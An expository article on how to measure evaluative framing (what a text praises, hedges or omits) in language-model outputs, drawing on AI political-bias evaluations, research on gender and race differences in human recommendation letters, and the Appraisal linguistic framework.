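# Measuring evaluative framing in the outputs of language models

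## Why scores for stance and refusal miss how a model evaluates

Evaluative framing is what a text praises or faults, how strongly it does so, what it hedges and what it leaves out. All writers produce it. It now matters in practice for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them to draft reference letters, performance reviews, biographies and summaries of public disputes. Such texts assess someone or something in nearly every sentence. Developers and academic researchers already test language models for bias, and many of their tests record whether the model declines the task (refusal) and what position its text openly takes for or against something (stance). A model can do well on both measures and still evaluate people unevenly.

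Consider an invented example. A professor gives a model a CV and asks for a short recommendation, then repeats the request with the same CV under another name. The CV lists a clinical trial that the candidate led and two articles about it in leading journals. The model returns these letters:

> Adam led the trial and published it in two leading journals. He is an outstanding scientist. I recommend him without hesitation.

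> Anna worked hard on the trial and appears well liked by her colleagues. I recommend her without hesitation.

The model refused neither request, and both letters end in the same recommendation, so their scores for refusal and stance are identical. The letters are also close in length, at 21 and 18 words. But they portray the two candidates differently. Anna's letter omits her two journal articles and the fact that she led the trial. It praises her effort, while Adam's praises his results. The verb "appears" makes the writer sound unwilling to fully vouch for a compliment, and researchers who study recommendation letters call such a phrase a doubt raiser. Anna's letter also has no equivalent of the sentence "He is an outstanding scientist" in Adam's.

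Anna's letter might pass as a brief and friendly reference if read alone. The unevenness is visible only in comparison with Adam's letter, because the two prompts are a matched pair, identical except for the feature being tested (here the name, and the gender it signals). The difference within a single pair could still be an accident, since a model usually produces a different text each time it runs, so an evaluator needs many pairs to claim a tendency.

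### Framing, stance, sentiment and error

A model can frame two people differently while taking the same stance on both, as with Adam and Anna. A difference in stance also does not prove that the framing is uneven, because a fair reviewer might recommend one candidate and reject another with a weaker record while describing both by the same standards and with the same care.

Sentiment analysis comes closer to measuring evaluative framing than stance or refusal scores do. It scores how positive or negative a text's wording is, regardless of what is being praised or criticised. It would probably rate Anna's letter a little lower, since "outstanding" is stronger than "well liked". But if the model had written that Anna worked tremendously hard and that her colleagues adore her, the gap in sentiment would shrink or even reverse, even though the letter would still leave out her leadership of the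 trial.

Checking for factual errors is not enough either. Anna may well have worked hard, and her colleagues may like her. A fact-checker could fairly object that the claim about her colleagues is unsupported, since a CV is no evidence of how they feel about her. But the fact-checker would not catch the omission, because no sentence in the letter denies that she led the trial.

The idea of framing comes from older research, much of it on news. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave a widely cited definition in a 1993 article in the *Journal of Communication*. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its causes, moral evaluation or remedy. He used "salience" to mean how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is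 to its audience. A writer can raise it by placing the information early, repeating it or tying it to something the audience already values. Entman also stressed that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

An evaluator can check selection and salience separately. Anna's letter fails on selection because it omits her articles. If the model had mentioned them in a subordinate clause after a sentence about her pleasant manner, the letter would match Adam's in selection but not in salience. Evaluative framing is narrower than Entman's concept because it includes causes and remedies only when they carry an assessment. It also needs finer categories for wording than he supplied. The Appraisal framework from linguistics offers some, distinguishing the kind of evaluation (Attitude), the room a text leaves for other views (Engagement) and the strength of the evaluation (Graduation).

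Entman located frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. A test of model outputs covers only the text. Separate studies would be needed to find out whether a hiring committee would rank Anna lower after reading her letter, and what inside the model produced the difference.

### What three evaluations record

The largest current test, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), measures stance almost exclusively. It draws 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing tasks, such as a request for a blog post about an issue, from 1.77 million opening prompts that real users sent to chatbots. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). Combining these with the templates yields 212 × 3 × 3,916, or about 2.49 million prompts. The paper calls the versions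 "framings", but the word refers to the prompt, not the model's output. Its experiments used 1,000 of the templates and sampled five responses to each prompt.

Another language model, Llama-3.1 70B, then labeled each response "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral/ambivalent", "mostly con", "only con" or a refusal. The results cover eight models that were current in November 2024 and are now dated, but they show what the method can detect. When a neutral prompt only named an issue, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, took the same stance in most of its responses on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of these, the stance was for or against.

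The two "mostly" labels do capture some framing. They apply when a response overwhelmingly favours one side but briefly mentions the other. GPT-4o-mini hedged in this way in most of its responses on 77 issues when asked to write positively, and on 86 when asked to write negatively. Röttger and colleagues treat this as a subtle distortion, because users received views they had not asked for. Their classifier also performed worst on this part of the scale. Its macro F1 score against human labels (an average of accuracy across the categories, with a maximum of 1) was 0.77, and rose to 0.88 when the "only" and "mostly" labels were merged.

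Even a perfect classifier could not capture a hedge like the one in Anna's letter on this scale. "Appears well liked" mentions nothing negative, so if the candidate were the issue, both letters would count as "only pro". Similarly, a five-point stance scale does not record the difference between a political essay that praises capitalism for rewarding talent and one that praises it for keeping people busy.

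OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built a test that reaches further into the text. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five questions per topic: one neutral, two that lean mildly liberal or conservative, and two in emotionally charged language from either side. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores every response from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, along five axes:

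- user invalidation, or language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's phrases in scare quotes;
- user escalation, or language that takes up the user's political slant and amplifies it;
- personal political expression, where the model presents a political opinion as its own;
- asymmetric coverage, where a response emphasises one perspective or omits others although several are legitimate;
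- political refusals without a valid reason.

Two of these axes concern the wording of a response, and asymmetric coverage concerns selection in roughly Entman's sense. OpenAI states that bias lies partly in what a speaker emphasises, excludes or implies, even when the individual facts are correct. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The bias that appeared was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation, and charged liberal prompts produced more of it than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also ran the method on a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

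The design has limits for anyone who wants to reuse it on letters. The asymmetric coverage axis applies only where several viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for one side. A user who requests a recommendation letter is asking for one side, so the axis arguably would not apply, and Anna's letter lacks an achievement rather than a viewpoint. The five questions on each topic also differ in substance. On immigration, for instance, the mildly conservative question is about the costs of an open border, while the mildly liberal one is about why conservatives oppose people arriving at it. Good answers to these questions should differ, so an evaluator cannot infer from different wording that the model treated the two sides differently.

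*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, directly compares responses to paired requests on the same contested topic from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays in favour of Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The set contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and covers nine types of task, including essays, stories, analysis and jokes. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, applies three criteria. For *even-handedness*, it checks whether both responses are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence; three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. For *opposing perspectives*, it checks whether a response includes caveats, qualifications or counterarguments. The third criterion is refusal.

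Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

That last measure is close to a count of hedges, but an overall rate doesn't show which side the hedges fall on. Suppose half the responses argue for each side. A model that adds caveats to 35% of the responses on each side would have the same overall rate as a model that adds them to 70% on one side and none on the other. Whether the even-handedness criterion detects the second model's imbalance depends on whether the grader treats caveats as weakening an argument. Anthropic published the dataset and the grader's instructions, so an auditor can rerun the test and calculate the rate for each side.

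Anthropic considered stricter word matching and decided against it. Anthropic argues that if evaluators required qualifiers such as "although" in the same position in both responses, models would rarely pass, because word choice varies even between balanced texts. If evaluators checked only that the two responses were about equally long, they would miss subtler bias, such as more persuasive language for one side. Anthropic chose its criteria as a compromise between these extremes. The argument is sound, but it applies only to a rule that every pair must satisfy. Evaluators can let wording vary within pairs and still check whether, across several hundred pairs, "appears" and "worked hard" turn up more often beside one name than the other.

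How much framing affects the even-handedness score also depends on the grader. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, though a study of a judge model's reliability would normally make that correction. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes, in an appendix, a pattern in the disagreements on a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both sides received helpful answers but one answer was notably more persuasive or clearer, whereas Claude marked such pairs as uneven. At least some of the disagreement therefore concerned framing, so high overall agreement is weak evidence that two graders would agree about letters like Adam's and Anna's, which differ only in framing.

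Newer models score higher on the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. These results come from runs without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation. Even-handedness improved because the model responded more evenly to requests for humorous political stories and to requests to convince the user of a position. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to distinguish between models, and the test was never meant to register every difference in wording.

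The same document also covers demographic bias, but with a different method. It uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test that other researchers published in 2021, which contains questions about people who differ in age, race, gender or another attribute. In one item, new members of a book club meet two organisers, one aged 78 and one aged 22, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds a detail that makes the answer clear. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of the others correctly. The benchmark scores a choice among answers, and the paired prompts score free writing but vary politics, so neither covers a reference letter in which only the candidate's name changes.

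### Developers' rules on selective emphasis

Uneven framing is worth measuring whether or not developers have promised to avoid it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their models' conduct that explicitly mention emphasis and omission, and auditors can use these rules as a standard to test against.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) prohibits the assistant from steering users toward an agenda of its own. It lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and the concealment of relevant facts as forms of steering. A separate rule on honesty covers lying by omission, defined as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Some of the worked examples concern tone. In one, a user asks what a jirga is. The compliant answer describes a traditional council of elders, its value to communities and criticism of some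 of its rulings. The non-compliant answer, which OpenAI labels judgmental, calls it a tribal council that modern courts should probably replace. OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, but the changes it names in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own capabilities, not selective emphasis.

Anthropic's rule is part of a broader standard of honesty. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude should never try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, deceptive framing, "selective emphasis" or "misleading implicature". Anthropic still leaves room for tact. In its example, a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not claim that nothing could have helped, but it may point out that hindsight gives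 a clarity they didn't have at the time. Claude may let compassion guide its emphasis and wording as long as the person does not come away with a false belief.

So an auditor cannot treat all selective emphasis as a breach. Most of these rules also refer to a purpose, such as an agenda, an attempt to create a false impression, or deliberate withholding, and an auditor cannot establish the purpose from the wording of a pair of letters. Letters are also hard to judge under Anthropic's rules because the honesty standard covers only Claude's sincere first-person assertions and exempts, for example, a persuasive essay that a user has requested. A letter drafted for a professor to sign looks closer to the essay, since the opinion in it will be the professor's. But the professor may sign it without noticing what the draft left out.

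OpenAI's rule on fairness is easier to test because it requires consistency and does not depend on motive. The assistant should ignore irrelevant details and keep "applying the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a score from 1 to 5 for a proof of the Pythagorean theorem, once with the student's name given as Mike and once as Maria. If the same proof gets a 5 for Mike and a 4.5 for Maria, the assistant has violated the rule. The example covers only the score, but a teacher would usually want a comment as well, and a model could give both students a 5 while calling Mike's proof elegant and Maria's careful.

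OpenAI has since turned the whole document into a test. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking uses a short rubric to grade each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and refer to other evaluations for detail on particular issues. For measuring framing, a bigger problem than the low resolution is that the grader judges each conversation separately, so it cannot compare Anna's letter with what the model wrote about Adam.

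## What studies of recommendation letters counted and found

Researchers have compared sets of recommendation letters by human writers since at least the 1980s. They coined "doubt raiser" and defined several other categories that an evaluator can apply to a model's letters. They disagree about how much letters for different groups differ, for reasons that matter to anyone planning a similar comparison.

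Recommendation letters are a useful case because nearly all of them favour the candidate. Rachul, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Reading between the lines*, interviewed 18 medical faculty members at the University of Manitoba in Canada about letters for applicants to specialist training. Writers generally decline to recommend someone they don't support, and those who accept are reluctant to mention a weakness. Readers know this and look for subtler signals. One interviewee took the phrase "with enough time he has matured" as a warning, and another said the important part of a letter is what it leaves out. A third considered lukewarm letters "really very bad", since nobody sends a terrible one. Too much praise could also make a reader wonder why the writer wasn't keeping such an outstanding candidate.

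Recommendation letters vary little in stance, so most of the information is in how strongly the writer praises the candidate, what the writer hedges and what the writer leaves out. Letters also share a purpose and a rough structure, and the candidate's CV separately records what the writer could have mentioned.

### Missing basics and doubt raisers

Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, examined all 312 recommendation letters for the faculty a large American medical school hired between 1992 and 1995. Of these, 89 were for women, 222 for men and one for a couple. Each hire had about three letters, and men wrote 85% of the letters. For legal reasons, the school could not share letters for rejected applicants.

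Trix and Psenka expected a letter to cover three things: the writer's relationship with the applicant and commitment to the recommendation, some specifics about the applicant's work and record, and an assessment of the applicant's traits or achievements. If one or more of these was missing, they called it a letter of minimal assurance. In one example, the head of a psychiatry department explains how he knows a doctor, calls her "knowledgeable, pleasant, and easy to get along with" and recommends her without hesitation, but gives no information about her work. Trix and Psenka also coded the letter as containing no assessment, although "knowledgeable" is arguably one, so another coder might have disagreed.

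Letters of minimal assurance made up 15% of the letters for women and 6% of those for men. Most of them were only 70 to 100 words long, but an equally short letter for a man counted as a full recommendation because the writer mentioned his fellowship and the extraordinary number of papers he wrote during it.

Trix and Psenka developed the category of doubt raisers from an earlier one, negative language. While coding the letters, they decided that open criticism belonged with five other kinds of remark that could make a reader hesitate.

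| Kind | Example from the letters | Why it may raise doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Negative language | "She has a somewhat challenging personality" | It names a fault. |
| Hedge | "He appears to be a highly motivated colleague" | The writer does not fully vouch for the compliment. |
| Potentially negative comment | "he responds well to feedback" | He may have needed a lot of it. |
| Unexplained comment | "now that she has chosen to leave the laboratory" | The reader has to guess why she left. |
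| Faint praise | "She worked hard on projects that she accepted" | She may have turned down others. |
| Irrelevancy | "She is quite close to my wife" | The writer may have had nothing more substantial to offer. |

At least one doubt raiser appeared in 24% of the letters for women and 12% of the letters for men. Letters that contained any had an average of 1.7 for women and 1.3 for men. Trix and Psenka do not break the totals down by kind, so the gap could come mainly from hedges, open criticism or irrelevant details. An auditor who uses this category should count each kind separately.

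A letter can contain doubt raisers and still recommend the candidate emphatically. The longest letter for a woman, at 849 words, ends by recommending her "without reservation" for an associate professorship. Shortly before that, the writer calls her performance especially impressive given her personal difficulties, and then describes her medical problems in detail. Trix and Psenka call this apparent commendation, because the sentence is phrased as praise but most of what the reader learns from it is damaging.

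The studies also counted words and titles. They use "standout" for adjectives such as "excellent", "superb" and "outstanding", and "grindstone" for adjectives that praise effort, such as "hardworking", "conscientious" and "meticulous".

| Share of letters containing | Letters for women | Letters for men |
|---|---|---|
| A title other than "Dr", such as "Chief Resident" | 3% | 12% |
| "Accomplishment" or "achievement" | 3% | 13% |
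| "Compassionate", or a remark about relating well to patients and staff | 16% | 4% |
| A grindstone adjective | 34% | 23% |
| A standout adjective | 63% | 58% |
| "Research" | 48% | 50% |

The last two rows show almost no disadvantage for women, but Trix and Psenka had the impression that the men received stronger praise. They then counted repetitions. Among letters with at least one standout adjective, those for men averaged 2.0 such adjectives and those for women averaged 1.5. Among letters that mentioned research, 62% of those for men mentioned it more than once, compared with 35% of those for women. The size of the gap therefore depended on whether they counted letters containing a word or occurrences of the word.

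Finally, they listed the nouns that followed "her", "his" or the applicant's name in the possessive, using a random sample of 89 of the men's letters to match the number for women. The most common groups of phrases were "her training", "her teaching" and "her application" for women, and "his research", "his skills and abilities" and "his career" for men. This method doesn't require a list of evaluative words in advance, and comparing the two lists can reveal that a topic common for one group is rare for the other.

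A missing title or achievement is hard to interpret without the CV, since the applicant may not have had one to mention. In one case, Trix and Psenka knew that a writer had failed to mention that the woman he was recommending had been head of paediatric cardiology. Their statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the test before seeing the data, and they developed several categories while reading the letters in which they then counted them. Their findings are best treated as hypotheses to test on other letters.

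### Effort, ability and overall tone

In 2007, Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki used text analysis software on 886 letters for 235 men and 42 women who had applied, successfully or not, for faculty posts in chemistry or biochemistry at an American research university. Their word lists covered standout and grindstone words, ability words such as "talented", "brilliant" and "creative", and words about teaching and research. Only the standout words clearly differed, with more of them in letters for men. In a passage that the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, they report that the men and women had similar qualifications, and that letters for women were neither more tentative nor more focused on teaching and hard work. They replicated the difference in the strength of praise that Trix and Psenka had found, but not most of the earlier study's findings.

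Schmader and her colleagues also found that letters with more standout words tended to contain more ability words and fewer grindstone words. That fits the idea that writers treat effort as a substitute for talent, though it doesn't prove that readers do the same.

Another pair of categories comes from social psychology. Agentic words describe someone who leads, asserts themselves and achieves ("ambitious", "confident", "independent"), while communal words describe someone who cares for others and gets along with them ("kind", "helpful", "tactful"). Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) counted both in 624 letters for 194 applicants to junior posts in a psychology department, in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*. They controlled for publications, honours, teaching, years of training and the position applied for, and their statistical model accounted for several letters being about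 the same person.

Letters for women contained more communal adjectives, and letters for men contained more agentic ones. Both associations were small, with standardised coefficients of 0.16. Communal adjectives made up only 0.69% of an average letter and agentic ones 0.81%, so a word or two could matter. A broader index of agentic language, which included words such as "know", "earn" and "think", showed no overall difference between men and women.

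Madera and colleagues then removed names and gendered words from the letters and asked six psychology professors to rate how hireable each applicant seemed. Letters with more communal language received lower ratings. Neither agentic language nor the applicant's gender made a significant difference. According to the review *Why so Few, Still?*, a later study by Madera (2018) again found more doubt raisers in letters for women after controlling for productivity.

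In *Gender differences in recommendation letters for postdoctoral fellowships in geoscience*, Dutt, Pfaff and colleagues (2016) studied 1,224 letters from 54 countries for 452 applicants. They had each letter coded for overall tone, because word counts cannot capture the impression that a whole letter makes. An excellent letter presented the applicant as a potential top scientist or as better than others, a good letter presented a solid scientist, and a doubtful letter questioned the applicant's calibre. Only 31 letters (2.5%) were doubtful, with similar shares for women (2%) and men (3%). But 15% of the letters for women were excellent, compared with 24% of those for men.

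After controlling for letter length and for the writer's region and gender, Dutt and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.78. The odds, meaning the number of excellent letters divided by the number of good ones, were therefore half as high for women as for men. They describe women as "only half as likely" to receive an excellent letter, which overstates the gap, since the raw rate for women (15%) was a little over three fifths of the rate for men (24%). They also did not control for the applicants' qualifications. Still, rating letters on a coarse three-point scale revealed a difference that a test for negative letters would have missed.

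### Differences by race and ethnicity

Studies of race are fewer and cover less varied groups. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) covers the largest set of letters, 6,362 for 2,227 candidates who applied to a US policy institution and reported their own race, ethnicity and gender. Letters for Asian candidates were shorter, with fewer standout words and more grindstone words. Their writers were also 30 to 40% less likely to recommend the candidate to a top department. Letter writers in economics often name the level of department that would suit a candidate, so this measure relies more on an explicit judgement than on tone.

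The gap for Asian candidates remained after controls for the writer's characteristics. It was slightly larger when the writer was also Asian, which is the opposite of what we would expect if writers simply favoured people like themselves. Letters for Black or Hispanic candidates were weaker on some measures, but Hirtle and Kovner had to combine the two groups because only about 1% of the candidates identified as Black. They also summarise two studies of letters for medical training, by Chapman and colleagues (2022) and Powers and colleagues (2020). Between them, these studies found fewer standout words or more grindstone words in letters for candidates from underrepresented minorities.

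Close reading finds devices that word lists miss. *Race and Gender Bias in Internal Medicine Program Director Letters of Recommendation* (2021) covers 56 letters for doctors whom a cardiology programme had selected for interview. Its coders found hedges and faint praise only in letters for Black, Latino or female applicants. One writer praised a Black man because he "frequently completes most required tasks within the expected timeframe". The coders also noticed how writers joined two compliments. In one letter, a white man was "simultaneously" compassionate and intellectually curious. In another, an Asian woman did not call attention to herself, "but" her knowledge was readily apparent, which presents her modesty as a drawback.

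These examples are useful for building a codebook but poor evidence of how common such framing is. The sample was small and deliberately included extra letters for underrepresented applicants, and both coders knew each applicant's race and gender while looking for bias. Some writers had followed a national template with a separate section for each clinical skill. Their letters for underrepresented applicants contained less communal language than the free-form ones, which suggests that the way a letter is requested can affect its framing.

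### Weak, null and contrary results

*Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough challenge to the idea of a general bias against women. The researchers compared 1,161 letters for jobs in experimental particle physics, where about 15% of faculty are women, with 1,045 for jobs in psychology and sociology, where most faculty are women. They expected more bias in physics. Using eight word lists, including the standout, grindstone, ability, agentic and communal ones, they found that the letters did not describe women as less agentic, less outstanding or more communal than men in either field.

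Three differences in physics reached the usual threshold for significance. Female writers used more positive words about women than about men. Male writers used fewer negative words about women than about men, but more grindstone words. None of the three differences would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Bernstein and colleagues then searched the letters for any word that writers used more for one gender. In physics, "brilliant" appeared in 16 of 198 letters for women (8%) and 28 of 963 letters for men (3%). But letters for men were more likely to contain variants of "talented", "intellectual", "creative" and "innovative". Opposite differences like these can cancel out in a total count of ability words, so equal totals don't mean writers chose the same words for women and men.

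Several medical studies also found few or no gender differences. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* (2026) examined 431 letters for applicants to neurology training and found no significant gender differences in its main analysis. When it split the letters by the writer's academic rank, it found one difference, which was that full professors used more gendered language when they wrote about men. *Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants* (2019) examined 1,318 letters for men and women with similar records. Its software detected differences in four categories ("authentic", "leisure", "feel" and "biological processes"), none of which corresponds to talent, effort or leadership.

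Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied applicants to master's programmes in computer and data science in *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation for computer science*. According to Hirtle and Kovner, letters for women were longer, more specific and more positive than letters for men.

In Hirtle and Kovner's economics letters, which date from 2017 to 2020, women received more grindstone words and fewer recommendations to top departments, so the bias has not simply faded in every field since the 1990s. Hirtle and Kovner describe similar findings by Eberhardt and colleagues (2023) at a large British university, where letters for women contained more grindstone terms and, in some cases, fewer terms for ability. Schmader's sample included only 42 women and the physics sample only 39, so both studies could have found no difference even if a moderate one existed.

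### What else could produce a difference

Letters for men and women may differ because the candidates' records differ. In *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants*, a study of 1,707 letters, the men's exam scores averaged the 61st percentile and the women's the 51st, though their research output was similar. A writer who described exam performance accurately would praise the men more. The paper also reports that letters for men were longer, at 518 words against 492. But three quarters of the letters were for men, so the paper's overall average of 498 words is possible only if those two figures are swapped.

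Similar problems affect comparisons by race. The ophthalmology researchers dropped their racial comparison because test scores and grades differed between the groups. Controls for publications and honours help, but they don't cover everything a supervisor knows. Madera and colleagues accept that the women in their sample may actually have behaved more communally than the men.

Another possible explanation is who writes the letters. In Bernstein's social science sample, female writers used more communal words than male writers did, but used them equally for men and women. Women wrote 51% of the letters for female candidates and 32% of those for male candidates, so pooling all the letters would make the female candidates look more communal even if every writer treated both genders alike. Female writers used only about one more communal word per 1,000 than male writers did, so the 19-point difference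 in authorship would add only about a fifth of a word per 1,000 to the female candidates' letters. The effect could be larger in a field where male and female writers differ more.

Conventions also vary by field. Particle physicists used grindstone words about twice as often as social scientists did, for men and women alike, so these words may be a compliment in a field that depends on long experiments. Physicists also routinely state the limits of what they know, for example by writing that they cannot assess a candidate's analysis skills, so Bernstein and colleagues did not count doubt raisers. But in the geoscience study, remarks such as "I don't know him/her very well" were typical of a doubtful letter. If men and women are unevenly distributed across specialties, differences in convention can be mistaken for differences in how letter writers treat men and women. Trix and Psenka tried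 to group the 37 specialties in their sample but gave up. They also could not reliably separate research posts from clinical ones, which matters for a count of the word "research".

The letters are only for successful applicants, so the observed gap between women's and men's letters could be too small or too large. If the school required stronger letters from women than from men, the women with the weakest letters would be missing from the files and the true gap would be larger. If the school made a special effort to hire women despite lukewarm letters, the true gap would be smaller.

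Testing many categories also makes false positives more likely. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated features at the 5% level should expect one. Bernstein and colleagues ran 44 tests on letter features and authorship, so they should have expected about two. The software used in the ophthalmology study produces about 90 measures, and testing all of them would yield four or five differences by chance, about as many as the study reports.

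Looking at the overall pattern instead of single words is reasonable, but it also needs care. In Bernstein's open search, 9 of 11 gendered terms of endorsement in physics favoured men, and 12 of 16 in social science favoured women. The paper gives p-values just under 0.03 for both patterns, but these are the probabilities of getting exactly those splits by chance. A standard two-sided test also counts every split at least as uneven, and gives about 0.07 for physics and 0.08 for social science.

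An evaluator who gives a model the same CV under two names avoids differences in record, writer, field and selection. The evaluator still has to account for testing many categories and for the similarity between texts that share a source.

### Allowing for several letters about one applicant

Trix and Psenka's percentages for doubt raisers correspond to about 21 of the 89 letters for women and 27 of the 222 for men. That leaves 68 and 195 letters without one. The odds ratio is

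(21 ÷ 68) ÷ (27 ÷ 195) ≈ 2.2,

so the odds that a letter contained a doubt raiser were a little more than twice as high for women. The uncertainty is easiest to calculate on the logarithm of this ratio, which is 0.80. Its standard error is the square root of 1/21 + 1/68 + 1/27 + 1/195, or about 0.32. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 4.2.

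This calculation treats the 311 letters as independent, but each applicant had about three, and letters about the same person tend to resemble each other. If a doctor has published little, for example, all three writers may hedge about her research. The usual correction multiplies the variance by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of letters per applicant and ρ is the correlation between letters about the same applicant. Trix and Psenka do not report this correlation. If we assume it is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, and the 311 letters carry about as much information as 194 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.41 and the interval widens to about 1.0 to 5.0. The best estimate is still a doubling of the odds, but the interval barely excludes no difference.

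The table repeats the calculation for two other results from the same letters and for "brilliant" in physics, where applicants averaged 4.7 letters each. The counts for Trix and Psenka's results are reconstructed from rounded percentages.

| Feature | Letters for women | Letters for men | Odds ratio | 95% interval if letters are independent | 95% interval if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt raiser | 21 of 89 | 27 of 222 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.2 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
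| Minimal assurance | 13 of 89 | 13 of 222 | 2.8 | 1.2 to 6.2 | 1.0 to 7.7 |
| Grindstone adjective | 30 of 89 | 51 of 222 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.9 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| "Brilliant" (physics) | 16 of 198 | 28 of 963 | 2.9 | 1.6 to 5.5 | 1.2 to 7.4 |

The grindstone result is the weakest of the four because its interval reaches 1.0 even before the correction. Later authors often cite it as evidence that writers praise women for effort. The result in favour of women in physics holds up best, although "brilliant" stood out in a search through thousands of words and its interval does not account for that search.

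Letters from a language model raise the same issue on a larger scale, because a model can write any number of them from one CV. With 20 letters per CV and a correlation of 0.3 between letters from the same CV, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Twenty letters from one CV therefore give about as precise an estimate of the model's overall rate of doubt raisers as three letters from three different CVs.

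## The Appraisal framework as a coding scheme

Most of the letter researchers counted words from lists, and the lists mix different kinds of information. "Standout" words show how strong a compliment is, "grindstone" words show what it praises, and "hedge" words show how far the writer commits to it. "She appears to be an exceptionally hard worker" could count under all three. The Appraisal framework lets a coder record these three kinds of information separately for the same phrase.

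*The Language of Evaluation* (Martin and White, 2005) sets out the full Appraisal framework, which has three parts, Attitude, Engagement and Graduation. Martin and White wanted to explain how writers build relationships with readers, and they offer their categories of Attitude as hypotheses. An auditor can use the categories without accepting the linguistic theory behind them.

### Attitude

Attitude covers feelings (Affect), assessments of people and their behaviour (Judgement) and assessments of things (Appreciation). Each has subtypes, and each subtype has a positive and a negative side. Most of the words in this table and the questions for Judgement and Appreciation come from Martin and White. The questions for Affect paraphrase their descriptions of each type.

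| Type | Question | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect: inclination | Does someone want it? | long for | wary |
| Affect: happiness | Is someone happy or fond? | cheerful, love | sad, hate |
| Affect: security | Is someone at ease? | confident, trusting | anxious |
| Affect: satisfaction | Is someone content with how things are going? | impressed, absorbed | bored, fed up |
| Judgement: normality | How special? | celebrated, lucky | odd, obscure |
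| Judgement: capacity | How capable? | gifted, experienced | naive, incompetent |
| Judgement: tenacity | How dependable? | thorough, tireless | hasty, distracted |
| Judgement: veracity | How honest? | frank, credible | deceptive |
| Judgement: propriety | How far beyond reproach? | fair, kind, modest | selfish, rude |
| Appreciation: reaction | Did it grab me? Did I like it? | exciting, lovely | dull, ugly |
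| Appreciation: composition | Did it hang together? Was it hard to follow? | balanced, lucid | contradictory, woolly |
| Appreciation: valuation | Was it worthwhile? | original, profound | derivative, shallow |

The words are examples and not a dictionary. "Slow" usually criticises someone's capacity, but it is a compliment in "the slow food movement".

Judgement matters most in recommendation letters. Martin and White group normality, capacity and tenacity as social esteem, and veracity and propriety as social sanction, which concerns morality and law. A research post depends mainly on capacity and tenacity, so a letter that mostly praises the candidate's honesty and kindness is positive but doesn't help much.

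Martin and White offer test sentences to tell the three main types apart. An Affect word fits "I feel ___ about it" (happy). A Judgement word fits "It was ___ of her to do that" (silly). An Appreciation word fits "I consider it ___" (beautiful). The tests work less well for "outstanding". "It was outstanding of him to do that" sounds wrong and "I consider it outstanding" sounds fine, which suggests Appreciation. But in "an outstanding scientist", the word assesses a person. Martin and White therefore also look at the target, treating "a skilful player" as Judgement and "a skilful innings" as Appreciation.

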